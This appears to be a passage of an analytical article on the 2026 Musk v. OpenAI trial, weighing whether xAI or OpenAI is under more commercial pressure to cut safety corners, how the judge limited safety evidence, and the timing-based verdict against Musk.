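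Musk's own history weakens even that point. A month before OpenAI was incorporated in 2015, he suggested to Altman that it could be an ordinary corporation with "a parallel nonprofit", according to Lopatto and Robertson. In 2017 the founders discussed a for-profit arm in which Musk would have held a majority stake, though he told jurors that his share would soon have shrunk as investors joined. In February 2025 he and a group of investors offered to buy OpenAI's assets. xAI itself started as a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to some public good as well as profit, but had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported the following year.

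Savitt asked why Musk had never started another nonprofit to build advanced AI. "I did. I created OpenAI," Musk replied, and asked why he would create another. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, called this his best moment under cross-examination. But his answer doesn't explain why, after losing OpenAI, he built xAI as the kind of company he considers risky. The natural explanation is that a nonprofit couldn't have raised enough money to compete. Altman gave the same reason for changing OpenAI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

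Savitt also asked Musk what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures. Musk answered that the company couldn't be safe because it wanted to make a profit. Asked about its "safety card", he smiled and said, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?"

Reporters gave this line a lot of attention because xAI publishes model cards too. It may have been a joke, and "safety card" isn't the usual name for the document, which OpenAI calls a system card. His answer about profit matters more. Seven months earlier, he had said under oath that xAI gives safety more weight than OpenAI does, a comparison that requires some knowledge of OpenAI's practices. When a lawyer asked about OpenAI's procedures, he judged its safety by its for-profit status. By that reasoning, xAI couldn't be safe either, because it is also for-profit.

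### Which company is under more pressure

Musk could rescue the argument by showing that xAI feels less commercial pressure than OpenAI. The evidence from 2026 makes that hard.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, Musk's AI business and Anthropic were all moving toward share offerings that could be among the largest ever. According to *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles* (Ostrovsky, 2026), SpaceX's purchase of xAI reportedly valued the AI company at about $250 billion, against OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion, and SpaceX was aiming to list its shares on 12 June at a value of up to $1.75 trillion. The same source reports that downloads of Grok had fallen by 60 percent since January and that more than 50 employees had left for competitors after the sale.

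A company that is losing users has a stronger reason to cut corners than one that is ahead. xAI had already looked for ways to catch up cheaply. On 30 April, Musk seemed to admit that it had "partly" trained its models on the output of OpenAI's. Asked why he would do this if he thought OpenAI's model was a danger, he said, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI," according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Training on a rival's output suggests that xAI was in a hurry, though it doesn't make Grok dangerous and might even make it safer if the rival's model behaves better.

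Musk has one good answer, which is that he controls SpaceX and could use its income from rockets and satellites to let xAI lose money for years while it tested Grok properly. OpenAI has no other business to fund it. But xAI's safety would then depend almost entirely on Musk's choices, and he has chosen speed at least as often as Altman has. OpenAI's nonprofit still formally controls the company, although critics doubt it would use that control against Altman.

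On balance, xAI is probably under at least as much commercial pressure as OpenAI.

### Why the jury heard so little about safety

Gonzalez Rogers had to decide how much of this the jury needed to hear. Musk was suing for breach of charitable trust, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had misused money he gave for a charitable purpose, and ChatGPT's safety was largely irrelevant to that claim.

The judge let OpenAI ask about xAI mainly because xAI gave Musk a motive. At a hearing in March, she said he was asking for billions of dollars that he could use "to compete with OpenAI", according to Daily Journal's *Musk's motives fair game in upcoming OpenAI trial, judge says*. Musk later asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit. That money would not have paid for xAI's computers, but the award could still have crippled xAI's competitor.

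Musk's side wanted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, to give the jury four opinions. In its March order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California admitted three: that AI is powerful, that it carries substantial risks without more work on controlling it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought these could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit, even though Russell offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices. She excluded his fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic, to the extent that it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction. Musk's lawyers had confirmed that Russell didn't adopt those estimates himself.

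Russell's opinion about incentives is the best expert support for Musk's first premise. It also covers every AI company, including xAI.

In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers excluded a series of posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. The order doesn't name him, but the date fits Jan Leike's complaint about "shiny products". She ruled that the posts were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. Courts restrict hearsay because the person who made the statement can't be cross-examined about it in court, so the ruling doesn't mean that the posts were wrong.

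During his testimony, Musk presented himself as a champion of safety, and OpenAI's lawyers began to ask whether racist or sexist training material could harm a model. After the jury left on 29 April, the lawyers argued over whether Musk had "opened the door" to questions about Grok's safety record by raising the subject of safety himself. Gonzalez Rogers wouldn't allow safety details about any specific product, Lopatto and Robertson reported, but she permitted limited questions about the profit motive because Musk had brought it up.

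The judge's ruling protected both sides by keeping jurors from hearing the details of Grok's "MechaHitler" posts and of OpenAI's failure to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter to the police.

The next morning Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued for letting Russell at least mention extinction. "We all could die," he said. Gonzalez Rogers refused. She found it ironic that Musk was developing the same technology, and said that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands", Ortutay reported. She repeatedly stopped both sides when they accused each other of not caring enough about safety, and wouldn't let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about AI safety, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

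Jurors still heard some safety evidence, including former employees' testimony about OpenAI's reviews. But the limits were sensible, because jurors would have needed weeks of evidence about tests, chat logs and images to compare the two companies fairly, and none of it would have shown whether Altman had broken a promise to a donor.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him two or three years to sue, depending on the claim. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI argued that the alleged harm had happened before cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022. The verdict was advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding.

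Microsoft's lawyer showed the jury a public post from September 2020 in which Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that Altman had later reassured him. Jurors gave no reasons for their verdict, but the post made it harder for Musk to argue that he had realized what was happening only in late 2022.

Musk said the court had ruled only on a "calendar technicality". He is right that jurors never reached the merits. According to The Decoder (2026), they answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. Musk also said that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity, but the verdict doesn't settle whether they did.

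He also announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Some headlines reported the appeal as already filed, but no news of a filing in this case seems to have appeared by early December. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) describes an appeal in a separate suit. No court has ruled on which company is safer, and a successful appeal by Musk would probably lead only to more argument about the charity.

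### Musk's public warnings

The best reply on Musk's behalf is that he has warned about AI for more than a decade, often when it did not benefit him. He testified that he raised the subject with President Obama in 2015 and with "anyone and everyone" else, until his brother told him it was "a buzzkill". Savitt doubted the story about Obama and asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety.

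Savitt also asked whether Musk had ever posted on X about regulating AI, and Musk didn't know offhand. In August 2024 he had posted that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models, including xAI, to adopt safety plans and let the state sue them over catastrophes. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The post would have helped Musk, because he took a more safety-minded position on the bill than OpenAI did.

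OpenAI counters that Musk didn't prioritize safety while he was with the company, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits*. One of its employees testified that Musk called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, KTVU reported. An insult from years ago, recounted by an opponent's employee, is weak evidence, and Musk's warnings are probably sincere.

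Even if Musk's warnings are sincere, they are weak evidence of how xAI behaves. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone can still build it at full speed because he thinks his rivals will continue if he stops. He can also ask for rules that bind every company and keep racing until they exist. That would explain how Musk can campaign for safety and run xAI as he has. But this reasoning justifies only the risks a company must take to keep up. xAI probably would not have lost the race by publishing Grok 4's safety report on time or by letting people on X stop Grok from editing their photographs.

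OpenAI's record shows the same gap from the other direction. It fought SB 1047 while maintaining a stronger written safety policy than xAI's.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Musk and Altman both backed the call, so supporting it doesn't set Musk apart. xAI would also give up less than OpenAI in a slowdown, because it is behind. An estimate from the research group Epoch AI, cited by Ostrovsky, put Grok about five months behind OpenAI's best model in May. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, while xAI released Grok 4.7, apparently without a model card. Neither Musk nor Altman had promised to slow down alone, so xAI broke no commitment by releasing a model. But it could have published a model card without anyone else's cooperation.
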